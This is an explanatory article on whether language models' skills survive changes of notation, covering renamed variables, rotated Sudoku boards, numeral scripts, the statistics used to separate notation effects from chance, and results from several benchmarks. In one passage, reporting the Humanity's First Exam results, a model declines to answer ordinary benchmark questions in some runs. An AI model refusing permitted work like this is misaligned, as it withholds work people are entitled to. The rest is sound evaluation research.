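# Surface Notation Sensitivity as a Test of Whether a Model's Skill Is Abstract

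## What does it mean for a skill to be independent of notation?

Surface notation sensitivity is the tendency of a language model to solve a problem written one way and fail the same problem written another. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Such programs now answer questions, write software and prove theorems. People usually judge them by the share of problems they solve, but that score doesn't show what a model has learned. It may work with the quantities and relations in a problem, or it may have learned responses that fit problems that look a certain way. Rewriting a problem in another notation is one way to find out, and most experiments so far have been in mathematics, arithmetic, logic and computer code.

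### One problem in several presentations

The 1938 Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for university students in North America, included a problem about a buoy made of a cylinder and two cones, all of the same height h and radius r. Its volume is V = (5/3)πr²h. For a fixed surface area, the volume is greatest when h is (2/5)√5, or about 0.89, times r.

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, rewrote this problem, along with the rest of the Putnam archive, by changing only the names of its quantities. The volume formula then takes forms such as these:

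- V = (5/3) π r² h
- volume = (5/3) π radius² altitude
- calendar = (5/3) π monument² daybreak
- mnbvcxza = (5/3) π qzxwvtnp² yrklsfhd

In another version the names mislead, and the volume goes by the name "surfacearea".

Each line comes from a different presentation of the problem. A presentation is one way of writing a problem, including its names, symbols, number format, wording, order, and division into tokens, the units that a model processes. An answer-preserving rewrite changes the presentation but not the logical problem or its answer, except to translate the answer into the new notation. In the original, the task is to find the ratio of h to r. In the third version, it is to find the ratio of daybreak to monument, and the number is still 0.89.

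Renaming preserves the answer only if the new names correspond one to one with the old. If r and h both became "monument", the formula would describe a different object, so the software that Hao and colleagues used rejects any new name that the problem already contains. The software also leaves π alone because π, unlike r, has a fixed meaning. Logicians call two expressions alpha-equivalent when they differ only by a legitimate renaming. *Names Don't Matter* (Işık and Li, 2026) gives the example of λx.x+1 and λy.y+1, which both denote the function that adds one to its input.

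Other rewrites preserve the answer without changing the names. In *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) rotated Sudoku boards, swapped lines of code that do not depend on each other, and reordered the definitions in a mathematics question.

A structure-changing rewrite alters the problem itself, such as its numbers, setting or answer, even if the solution method stays the same. Hao and colleagues also made one for the buoy, replacing the two cones with a single cone half as high and leaving the internal face out of the painted area. The solver must still express volume and surface in r and h, eliminate one variable, differentiate and check the endpoints, but the best ratio is now about 1.55. A model that solves the original and fails here may have had trouble with the new geometry or the harder algebra, so the failure is weak evidence of sensitivity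 to notation.

### Tokens, written reasoning and familiar notation

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark, and averages about four characters of English. Spaces and capitals matter, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens. A rewrite that looks trivial to a reader can therefore give the model a longer sequence of different tokens, and how the text is split varies from one model to another.

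Many current models write out their reasoning in intermediate steps before giving a final answer. *Reasoning*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, explains that this text becomes part of the material the model uses to produce its response. A model can therefore use the intermediate steps to rewrite a problem from unfamiliar notation into a familiar form, then solve the rewritten version.

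How familiar a notation is depends on how often people write it. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 sets of numerals and estimated how often each occurs in text data. The digits 0 to 9 in their usual shapes made up 72.4% of all digits. Devanagari numerals, which Hindi uses, made up 9.1% and Tamil numerals 0.1%, while the Balinese and Javanese shares rounded to zero. A place-value sum is no harder in Tamil numerals than in the usual ones, but a model's training data contains far fewer examples in Tamil numerals.

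Ciphers show the same imbalance. Rot-13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, and rot-2 moves each letter two places. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) estimates that rot-13 is about 60 times as common as rot-2 in internet text, though the two are equally complex. The size of the shift is arguably part of the problem rather than its notation, so this example is less clear-cut than a change of numerals. Neural networks generally do better on tasks with more training examples, so one would expect a system that learned its skill from examples to do better with common notations than with rare ones.

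### The inference from failure to heuristic

An abstract skill works on the relations in a problem, so it carries over to any notation the model can read. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) describes the step that produces such a skill as replacing particular values with variables, which yields a function that applies to new cases. A format-bound heuristic is a rule or memorised association that gives right answers only in the presentations it was learned from.

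1. A solver that works on the relations in a problem will solve it in every notation that the solver can read.
2. This model solves the problem in one notation and fails it in another that it can read.
3. Therefore the model does not work on the relations, and its success depends on something specific to the first notation.

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) state the first premise most plainly in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* Addition consists of summing digits and carrying, and neither depends on the digits' shapes. Any system that really implements addition should therefore perform equally well after any one-to-one replacement of digits by symbols. *Embers of Autoregression* makes the same argument about ciphers. Shifting each letter back by n places works equally well for every n, so we might expect a person who can decode a rot-13 message to decode one that uses any other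 shift.

The argument is valid, but its premises may not both hold in a given experiment, since misread symbols, chance or a flawed test can also produce the failure. *Embers of Autoregression* adopts a weaker form of the conclusion, that one variant is harder for models than another, whether or not they can do both. Accuracy alone may miss this difference in difficulty. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early OpenAI model with built-in written reasoning, on forming acronyms from the first letters of words (the common variant) and from the second letters (the rare one). The model scored 100% on the common variant and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one.

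Answering correctly after a problem is rewritten in a new notation does not show that a model's skill is abstract. Barman and colleagues explain why with a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well, an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. No finite record of correct answers settles which operation the person was following. Likewise, a model can succeed in twenty notations and fail in the twenty-first.

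### Invariance and equivariance

The practice of changing an input and checking how the output changes comes from software engineering, where it is called metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to language software with a method called CheckList. One test replaced place names in tweets about airlines, which should not affect whether a program classes the tweet as positive or negative. A commercial program from Google failed in 20.8% of cases.

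That test checks for invariance: the output should stay the same when the input changes. Mathematics problems often need something else. Take "solve x + 3 = 10 for x", with the answer x = 7. If k replaces x, the right answer becomes k = 7, and a solver that still replied "x = 7" would be using a name that the question no longer contains. The output ought to change, and in exactly the way the input did. This property is equivariance, and Hong and colleagues write it as

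D(gx) = gD(x).

Here x is the problem, g is the rewrite and D is the solver. On the left, D solves the rewritten problem. On the right, D solves the original problem and g then rewrites the answer. Equivariance holds when the two results are the same. For Sudoku, turning the puzzle a quarter turn should give the same completed grid, also turned a quarter turn. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves answers unchanged, although Işık and Li use the term for equivariance itself, which they prove for the renaming of variables. Since many models choose their words partly at random, Hong and colleagues also define a probabilistic version, in which every presentation of a problem should give the same distribution of answers once the rewrite is undone.

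The equation does not involve the correct answer, so an equivariant solver can be consistently wrong. For example, *Learning to Execute* (2014), an early study of neural networks that predict the output of programs, describes a shortcut that adds each column of digits separately and ignores the carry. For 47 + 38 this gives 75 instead of 85. If the digits are translated into any other symbols, the shortcut gives the symbols for 75. It satisfies D(gx) = gD(x) for every renaming of the digits, but it is right only when neither column produces a carry, which is true of 1,980 (24%) of the 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99. A test that only compares outputs across presentations would not detect these errors.

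### Three ways to add two numbers

A toy case shows the difference between having a method and having one that doesn't depend on notation. Three solvers each add any two numbers from 10 to 99 without error.

The lookup table stores all 8,100 pairs with their sums, as strings of familiar digits, and does no arithmetic. The column adder stores only the 100 sums of two single digits, also in familiar digits, and a rule for carrying. It works from right to left. The general adder follows the same procedure but also has a symbol reader, which can use a key to assign each symbol its value and write the result in the same symbols.

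If we replace the digits 0 to 9, in order, with ◇ ◆ ○ ● △ ▲ □ ■ ☆ ★, the problem 47 + 38 becomes △■ + ●☆, and the correct answer is ☆▲.

| Solver | Familiar digits, 10 to 99 | Familiar digits, longer numbers | New symbols, no key | New symbols, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Right | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Column adder | Right | Right | Fails | Fails |
| General adder | Right | Right | Fails | Right |

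Without a key, all three fail, but this is not a defect in the general adder. Ten symbols can stand for ten digits in 3,628,800 ways, and nothing in △■ + ●☆ shows which one is intended. The rewrite removes information that the answer depends on, so strictly it does not preserve the answer. Solved examples could supply the key indirectly. With a real script such as Devanagari, a model may already have learned the key in training.

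With the key, the general adder reads ■ and ☆ as 7 and 8, adds them to get 15, writes ▲ for the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, which it writes as ☆. The lookup table has no entry for △■ + ●☆ and cannot use the key. The column adder also stops, at the first column, because ■ + ☆ is not among its 100 stored sums.

The column adder follows an algorithm, since it carries correctly and can add numbers of any length, but it works with only one set of symbols. Following an algorithm is therefore different from being independent of notation. A column adder and a lookup table would both fail on new symbols, so that failure can't be used to distinguish them.

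Testing a network on longer numbers shows whether it has learned a general rule or only stored its examples, and so does testing it on new cases in the same notation. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) discusses a small network that learns addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around to zero at 113 as hours do on a clock. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. If the experimenter withholds many of them from training, a network that has only stored its examples will fail on the withheld pairs, whereas one with a general rule should succeed on all of them.

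A solver can also handle new symbols without being able to add in general. If the lookup table is given the general adder's symbol reader, it will correctly answer △■ + ●☆ and every other two-digit sum, in any symbols that come with a key, but it still cannot add three-digit numbers. Correct answers after a change of symbols are therefore evidence about how a solver reads a problem, and only indirectly about how it works out the answer.

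*Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) reports a version of the test with a key, run on real models. Each prompt contained a table showing what the replacement symbols stood for, followed by one addition of numbers with three to five digits. The symbols ranged from meaningless strings of letters to ordinary words, and in one case 34825 + 6071 became a question about the capital of France. The researchers accepted answers in either digits or the new symbols. A general adder would get 40,896 whatever the words meant.

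Real language models may not work like any of the three toy solvers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) traced arithmetic inside several models to individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. Each neuron responded to a particular pattern of inputs, and a correct answer required many of them together. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a full algorithm nor plain memorisation. A model built this way could keep only part of its skill in a new notation, whereas each toy solver either works in a notation or fails in it completely.

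## How can an effect of notation be told from chance?

A model that keeps only part of its skill in a new notation will fail some problems it used to solve, and it may solve a few it used to fail. Average accuracy can hide these changes because the losses and gains can cancel. Hong and colleagues tested LLaDA-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on problems from MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics questions. When they renamed the variables, accuracy rose slightly, from 28.5% to 30.2%. This net change came from 9.8% of all the problems going from wrong to right and 8.1% going from right to wrong. The losses were more than a quarter of the problems the model had originally solved.

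### Breaks and repairs

The break rate, b, is the share of all problems that a rewrite turns from solved to unsolved. The repair rate, r, is the share that it turns from unsolved to solved. Calculating them requires matching each problem with its own rewritten version, as in this table for LLaDA-8B:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in the original | 20.4% | 8.1% | 28.5% |
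| Wrong in the original | 9.8% | 61.7% | 71.5% |
| Total | 30.2% | 69.8% | 100% |

Any-view accuracy is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one presentation, here 38.3%. All-view accuracy is the share that it solves in every presentation, here 20.4%. With two presentations, the problems that make up the difference are exactly the ones that broke or that the rewrite repaired, so

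change in accuracy = r − b = 9.8 − 8.1 = 1.7 points

any-view − all-view = r + b = 9.8 + 8.1 = 17.9 points.

A change in wording could flip every result while leaving accuracy the same. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about inferences, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. Asking "Is it false that...?" instead of "Is it true that...?" reverses the right answer. Suppose that half the inferences are valid and a model always says yes. It will be right about every valid inference in the "true" wording and every invalid one in the "false" wording, so its accuracy is 50% both times even though every result changes. Most of the 29 models did favour one answer regardless of the logic, so Hasan and colleagues scored each model by the lower of its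 accuracies on questions where yes is right and questions where no is right, and only 9 models beat chance.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) is a standard way to check whether a change in accuracy on matched pairs could be due to chance. Hasan and colleagues report that Jiang and colleagues used it in 2024 on logic problems before and after changes to names and quantifiers. The test counts only the problems whose result changed. If a rewrite makes the problems neither harder nor easier overall, a result that changes is as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong, so the changes should split between the two directions like tosses of a fair coin.

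Take an invented case with 500 problems, of which 41 break and 49 are repairs. Accuracy rises by 8 problems, or 1.6 points, and 90 results flip, or 18%. The test statistic is the squared difference between breaks and repairs, divided by their sum. A continuity correction first takes 1 off the difference, because the counts are whole numbers and the theoretical curve is smooth:

(|41 − 49| − 1)² / (41 + 49) = 49/90 ≈ 0.54.

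The result is significant at the usual 5% level only if it exceeds 3.84. A fair coin would split 90 tosses at least this unevenly about 46% of the time. To reach significance, the split would have to be 35 to 55 or more uneven, which would change accuracy by at least four points.

So this case gives no good evidence that the new notation is harder or easier on average. Notation could still have an effect, because the test measures only how unevenly the flips divide. The new names might make some problems harder for the model and others easier. Or the model's output might be partly random, so that about 18% of results would flip even if researchers ran the original problems twice. Under either explanation, the numbers of breaks and repairs would be roughly equal. To tell the two apart, researchers need a repeat control, which means rerunning the unchanged problems to see how often their results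 flip.

### One Sudoku board in eight orientations

Sudoku suits this kind of experiment because a board can be presented in eight equivalent ways, as four rotations and their mirror images. For each problem, Hong and colleagues took a partly filled board and scored only the empty cells whose digit is the same in every valid solution.

They tested four diffusion language models, which start from masked text and can fill in its positions in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. The models first ran without randomness, always choosing the option with the highest predicted probability. All figures in the table are percentages.

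| Model | Cells scored | Average accuracy | Any-view accuracy | All-view accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 16 | 49.7 | 97.7 | 1.8 |
| LLaDA-8B | 24 | 20.3 | 75.2 | 0.1 |
| LLaDA-8B | 32 | 3.9 | 24.9 | 0.0 |
| Dream-7B | 24 | 89.3 | 100.0 | 53.8 |
| Dream-7B | 32 | 68.0 | 98.9 | 17.4 |
| iLLaDA-8B | 32 | 75.2 | 99.0 | 23.8 |
| LLaDA-MoE | 32 | 66.3 | 98.9 | 12.9 |

When boards had 32 cells to fill, Dream-7B, iLLaDA-8B and LLaDA-MoE each solved about 99% of them in at least one of the eight orientations, but only 13% to 24% in all eight.

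The gap between any-view and all-view accuracy also grows with the number of attempts, so a wide gap alone doesn't show an effect of notation. A solver with a 50% chance of solving a board on each try would solve 99.6% of boards at least once in eight tries and 0.4% all eight times. LLaDA-8B's results with 16 cells are similar. The model made no random choices, so the change of orientation must have caused the flips. But when a model gives two options almost equal probabilities, a tiny change in its input can change which one it picks, so a flip may reflect only a small change in those probabilities.

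### The repeat control

Hong and colleagues therefore also ran the models with some randomness and compared two sets of runs for each problem. In the first set, called a real orbit, the model attempts each of the eight orientations once. (In mathematics, an orbit is all the versions of an object that a group of transformations produces.) In the second, called a pseudo-orbit, it attempts the original orientation eight times. If orientation did not affect the chance of success, and the runs were independent, the two sets would have the same gap between any-view and all-view accuracy, apart from sampling error. For code and mathematics, each comparison paired an original with one rewrite, so each set contained two runs.

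The gap was larger for the real orbit in all 15 combinations of model and task. The excess was 21.8 to 81.5 percentage points on Sudoku, 9.5 to 15.0 on code and 3.1 to 6.8 on mathematics. The table shows the smallest and largest excess for each task, plus one more Sudoku result. In the two middle columns, the all-view figure comes before the any-view figure.

| Task and model | Same presentation repeated (%) | Different presentations (%) | Excess gap (points) |
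|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 16 cells, LLaDA-8B | 36.2 / 52.0 | 1.3 / 98.6 | 81.5 |
| Sudoku, 32 cells, iLLaDA-8B | 71.8 / 75.4 | 23.0 / 99.0 | 72.4 |
| Sudoku, 32 cells, LLaDA-8B | 1.4 / 6.2 | 0.0 / 26.6 | 21.8 |
| Code completion, Dream-7B | 40.9 / 59.3 | 29.3 / 62.7 | 15.0 |
| Code completion, LLaDA-MoE | 33.6 / 59.0 | 25.8 / 60.7 | 9.5 |
| Mathematics, Dream-7B | 14.3 / 17.5 | 9.1 / 19.2 | 6.8 |
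| Mathematics, iLLaDA-8B | 17.3 / 30.5 | 14.2 / 30.5 | 3.1 |

The effect is clearest for iLLaDA-8B on Sudoku, where it is too large for chance to explain. The model gave a mix of right and wrong answers on only 3.6% of boards when it attempted the same board eight times, but on 76% when it attempted each orientation once.

The mathematics results are much closer to chance. For LLaDA-8B, 12.6% of results differed between two runs of the same text, and 17.5% differed between an original and its rewrite. So most of the flips that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to notation could have happened without any rewriting. For iLLaDA-8B and LLaDA-MoE, the 95% confidence intervals for the excess include zero, so these runs do not establish an effect for either model. The iLLaDA-8B result also uses only 200 of the 582 available pairs.

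Sudoku's eight presentations offer more opportunities for a mixed result than the equations' two, so the larger figures for Sudoku do not by themselves show that models are more sensitive to the rotation of a board than to the names in an equation. The excess is also not exactly the share of flips that notation causes, because the amount of random variation can differ between presentations.

### Measuring the spread without mistaking noise for it

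With more runs, researchers can estimate the model's success rate in each presentation and compare the best with the worst. This introduces another error, because chance will separate the highest and lowest measured rates even if orientation has no effect. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% in all eight orientations, and the researchers run each one 16 times. The highest of the eight measured rates will average about 68% and the lowest about 32%.

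Hong and colleagues avoid this with an estimate of dispersion that doesn't use the best and worst rates. For m presentations, let p₁ to pₘ be the true success rates and p̄ their average. The quantity they want is the variance of these rates:

V = (1/m) Σ (p_g − p̄)²,

where the sum runs over every presentation g. It is zero if the model is equally likely to succeed in every presentation.

Putting measured rates into this formula would give too high a figure on average, because squaring turns random errors in either direction into positive numbers. The remedy is to multiply results from different rounds instead of squaring results from the same round. In each of K rounds, the model attempts every presentation once and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let c_g(k) be the score for presentation g in round k, minus the average score in that round. The estimate is then

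V̂ = [Σ c_g(k) c_g(l)] / [mK(K − 1)],

where the sum covers every presentation and every ordered pair of different rounds k and l. Random errors in separate rounds are independent, so their products average out to zero. A real difference between presentations recurs from round to round and remains.

Suppose a model attempts a problem in two presentations, A and B, in each of two rounds. If it gets A right and B wrong in both rounds, c is +½ for A and −½ for B each time, and V̂ is 0.25, the largest value V can take. If it gets only A right in the first round and only B right in the second, V̂ is −0.25. V̂ can be negative even though V, a variance, cannot. Discarding negative estimates would bring back the upward bias, so Hong and colleagues keep them and average over many problems. They used the measure mainly to compare ways of training small Sudoku models. If V is zero, the success rates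 are equal, but the model could still give different wrong answers in different presentations.

### Ordinary left-to-right models

To check whether the effect was peculiar to diffusion models, Hong and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which write from left to right as most language models do, on 500 Sudoku boards. With four cells to fill, Qwen2.5-7B solved every board in at least one orientation but only 1.6% in all eight. With two cells, Llama-3.1-8B solved 87.0% in at least one orientation and none in all eight.

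Some of these failures were answers that the scoring software could not read. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 25 unreadable answers among its 4,000 with two cells. It solved 435 boards in some orientations but not others. Unreadable answers could affect at most 25 of those boards, so at least 410 had eight readable answers, some right and some wrong. Qwen2.5-7B gave 663 unreadable answers, so the same kind of calculation gives a minimum of only 148 boards with both right and wrong readable answers.

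On 328 mathematics problems, each written in two to four ways, Qwen2.5-7B solved 47.0% in at least one version (any-view accuracy) and 29.9% in every version (all-view accuracy). Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.9% and 22.6%. Each model answered each text once, without randomness, so this comparison lacks the repeat control used for the diffusion models.

These models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the diffusion models whose names include their size are no larger. Their results show that the effect exists and how to measure it, but don't reliably indicate how large the effect is in the strongest models.

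### Variants of one problem are not separate evidence

Benchmarks often contain many versions of each problem, which makes the sample look larger than it is. GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions, has 5,000 variants, but they come from only 100 templates, each filled in 50 times with different names and numbers. Because the numbers change, these are structure-changing rewrites. If a model cannot follow a template's story, it will probably fail most of the 50 variants. If it always got either all or none of a template's variants right, 5,000 answers would give no more information about accuracy than 100. If the correlation between variants of a template is 0.5, the 5,000 answers are equivalent to about 196 independent ones, by a standard formula from survey statistics.

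An analysis that treats all the answers as independent will therefore find significant differences too often. Psychologists call a form of this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which Herbert Clark described in 1973. Researchers tested a few words or sentences and generalised to the whole language, without allowing for the chance that a different selection would have given different results.

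One solution is to resample whole templates. The computer draws 100 times at random from the 100 templates, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each template drawn keeps its original question and all its variants. The computer then recalculates the change in accuracy and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the finding depends on which templates happen to be in the set. Hong and colleagues do the same with base problems, keeping every presentation of a problem together.

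Another solution is a mixed-effects logistic model, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, wrote theirs in the usual shorthand as

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id).

Correct records whether an answer is right, Variant is 0 for an original question and 1 for a rewritten one, and Id identifies the template. Written out, the model is

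log(odds of a right answer) = α + β × Variant + u,

where u is higher for easy templates and lower for hard ones. The coefficient β measures the effect of rewriting after the model has allowed for these differences. It is easiest to interpret as an odds ratio, e^β. With an odds ratio of 0.8, for example, a template that the model solves 80% of the time in the original falls to 76% when rewritten, and one that it solves 50% of the time falls to 44%.

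This formula assumes that rewriting multiplies the odds by the same factor for every template, which may be false. Długosz and colleagues therefore combined it with resampling, fitting it to 2,000 resampled sets of templates for each language model. Resampling allows for some of the variation between templates that the formula omits. They found a significant change in accuracy for 8 of the 20 language models they tested, while a single fit to the full data had given significant results for two more. If rewriting had no effect, 20 tests at the 5% level would still produce about one significant result by chance, so they also report p-values corrected for the number of tests.

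### Success on every member of a family

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, applied both kinds of repetition to the strongest current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. The exam contains 544 simple questions in 136 families, each with an original and three variants. Each model answered every question six times. From these runs the researchers estimated the chance that a single answer is right, that four answers to one question are all right, and that all 16 answers are right when the model answers each question in a family four times.

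| Model | One answer (%) | Four answers to one question (%) | All 16 answers in a family (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

Scores inevitably drop from left to right because one failure in 16 answers fails the whole family. If each of Claude Opus 5.5's answers had an independent 91.2% chance of success, it would pass only 23% of families. It passed 63.0% because its failures were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall in the family score came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it failed in only some runs. Some failures were not reasoning errors. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of runs, which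 lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

Models' errors on the questions within a family were mostly independent. If they were fully independent, Claude Opus 5.5's 87.8% accuracy on single questions would give a family score of about 59%, which is close to its actual score. For the twelve best models, the family score was only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than an estimate made this way. If the models had failed because they lacked a skill that all four questions need, they would tend to miss those questions together, and the difference would be larger.

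This result does not establish sensitivity to notation, because the variants are related but not equivalent questions. They may change the objects, their arrangement or the answer, and the researchers kept a variant only if at least one of seven models had failed it during development. Different models also tended to fail the same member of a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three questions together produced only 11 failures, so that variant may simply be harder. Errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a position, accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

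## Does renaming variables, people or objects change which problems are solved?

Renaming is a cleaner test than asking a related question because it doesn't change the objects or the answer. Hao and colleagues, who rewrote the buoy problem, first posted their results in August 2025 and have since revised them. They collected all 1,051 Putnam problems from 1938 to 2024, of which 803 ask mainly for a proof and 248 for a calculation. They made five variants of each problem, four by renaming and one by changing its structure. They then tested 18 models on the resulting benchmark, PutnamGAP.

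### Four kinds of new name

One problem from 1939 asks for the length of the curve y² = x³ from the origin to the point where the tangent is at 45° to the x-axis. The answer is (8/27)(2√2 − 1), or about 0.54. This table shows what each kind of renaming could do to the equation:

| Kind of name | What the name suggests | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The usual mathematical symbol | y² = x³ |
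| Descriptive | The quantity's real role | verticcoor² = horizcoor³ |
| Unrelated | Nothing mathematical | walnutviolet² = teapotmarble³ |
| Misleading | A different mathematical object | primefieldorder² = matrixrank³ |
| Garbled | Nothing at all | xcq7h2zf² = rw9vkd3m³ |

The fifth variant, which Hao and colleagues call a kernel rewrite, keeps the solution plan but changes the mathematics. For this problem, the new curve is y⁴ = 16x⁶, and the task is to find its length between the points where the tangent is at 30° and 60°. OpenAI's o3 solved the original, but in the kernel version it found both points and then gave the straight-line distance between them instead of the length along the curve.

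To make these rewrites, o3 broke the official solution into steps, labelled each step with its method, put in new mathematical objects and rebuilt the solution. Hao and colleagues accepted a rewrite only after five separate runs of o3, acting as judges, had all approved it twice in a row.

Some of the renamings did not change the question. The buoy question describes the shape in words and contains no variables. The letters h, r and V appear only in the grader's reference solution. All four renamed versions therefore gave the models the same question as the original, so if a model solved one version and failed another, the renaming was not the cause.

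### Small changes in accuracy

Renaming lowered average accuracy by about one to three percentage points, and kernel rewrites by about ten. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of five models solved, and the average for all 18 models.

| Model | Original | Descriptive | Unrelated | Misleading | Garbled | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 72.8 | 72.9 | 63.5 |
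| Grok 4 | 60.1 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 45.5 |
| o3 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 46.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5 | 23.0 | 22.2 | 21.7 | 21.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| Average of 18 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 25.1 | 18.3 |

Misleading names and garbled names each had a small effect, lowering accuracy for all 18 models. Descriptive names lowered it for 14 and raised it for four, including o3.

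### The 40% loss rate

Hao and colleagues also measured how many of the problems that a model had solved were lost after a rewrite. If b is the number of problems that broke and s is the number that the model solved both times, the loss rate is

L = b / (b + s).

For the median model, the loss rate was 40% for renaming and 70% for kernel rewrites. Pooling the results of all the models gives 34% and 57%. The pooled rates are lower because strong models, which count for more because they solve more problems, tend to lose a smaller share.

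The loss rate is much larger than the fall in accuracy because L leaves out repairs. We can estimate the break and repair rates, as shares of all problems, from the pooled loss rates and the average accuracies:

| Rewrite | Loss rate (%) | Break rate (%) | Repair rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 30.0 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| Unrelated | 33.6 | 9.5 | 6.8 |
| Misleading | 35.7 | 10.1 | 7.2 |
| Garbled | 35.7 | 10.1 | 6.9 |
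| Kernel | 57.3 | 16.2 | 6.2 |

With descriptive names, the models failed 30% of the problems they had solved before, but they solved almost as many that they had failed. One would expect this if the names made little difference and the models' answers varied from run to run. Across the four renamings, the models gained about three problems for every four they lost. If those gains were due to chance, a similar number of losses probably were too. Roughly 30 of the 40 points could then be chance, and about 10 would be net harm from the new names.

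This is only an estimate, and PutnamGAP has no repeated renaming tests to confirm it. In the main experiment, each model answered each question once. Hao and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash three times on 87 problems, but only on the originals and the kernel rewrites. Accuracy was 26, 22 and 20 points lower on the kernel rewrites in the three runs, so chance does not explain that drop.

Grading may add to the variation. An AI grader marked the proofs and was told to fail a solution for any gap or error. The loss rate from renaming was 40% for proofs and 24% for calculations, which is a much larger difference than the one between descriptive and garbled names. Proofs may be less stable, or a strict grader may pass one version of an argument and fail a nearly identical one.

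### Are kernel rewrites just harder?

The kernel result cannot be due to chance, but it might occur because the kernel versions are harder. For example, another 1939 problem is about a catenary, the curve of a hanging chain, in a plane. Its kernel version is about a surface in n dimensions, and the solver must first explain why the problem reduces to two dimensions.

To check this, Hao and colleagues had an AI judge compare the difficulty of each original problem with that of its kernel rewrite, without being told which was which. The judge rated 487 of the rewrites as harder, 27 as easier and 537 as equally difficult. On those 537, accuracy fell by an average of only 3.4 points, compared with 2.0 for the most damaging kind of renaming. Much of the ten-point drop may therefore come from harder problems. The remaining drop is evidence that models have trouble applying a known method to new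 mathematics, but it is not much larger than the effect of renaming.

### Comparing the written solutions

Hao and colleagues argue that the two kinds of failure also look different in the models' written solutions. They took problems that a model had solved in their original form, replaced the names in its two solutions with the same placeholders, and compared the texts. They measured overlap as the number of distinct tokens that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either.

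The model's solution to a renamed problem overlapped more with its own solution to the original when it solved the renamed problem than when it failed. The difference averaged 0.75 standard deviations and had the same direction in all 72 combinations of model and renaming. It fell to 0.23 when the model's solution was compared with an expert's instead. Hao and colleagues conclude that when a model fails a renamed problem, it departs from its own earlier solution.

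A wrong solution will usually differ from a right one, whatever caused the error. If a model attempted the original problem twice and failed once, those two solutions would probably differ too, so the analysis would need such pairs to show that the drift comes from the names. It also cannot compare a kernel solution with the model's solution to the original problem, because the mathematics has changed. The only comparison available for both kinds of failure is with the expert's solution, where the figures are close, at 0.23 for renaming and 0.35 for kernel rewrites.

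The analysis excludes answers that were very short, either in absolute terms or compared with the model's original solution. Such answers made up 63% of Claude Opus 4's failures with misleading names, but only 2% of its failures with descriptive names. Claude Opus 4 seems to have given up on many of the problems with misleading names instead of reasoning wrongly about them.

### Giving the model the start of a solution

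In another experiment, four models tried again at problems they had solved in the original and failed after a rewrite. Sometimes they saw only the rewritten problem. Sometimes they also saw the start of an expert's solution, usually cut off at the first equation, or the start of their own earlier solution with the new names put in. A filter removed anything that gave away the answer. The table shows the percentage of failures that each model then solved, pooled over the four models:

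| Rewrite | Problem only | Expert's opening | Own opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 26.7 | 44.1 | 31.4 |
| Unrelated | 22.8 | 41.3 | 30.7 |
| Misleading | 24.8 | 37.6 | 30.1 |
| Garbled | 23.6 | 35.3 | 22.7 |
| Kernel | 15.8 | 23.3 | Not tested |

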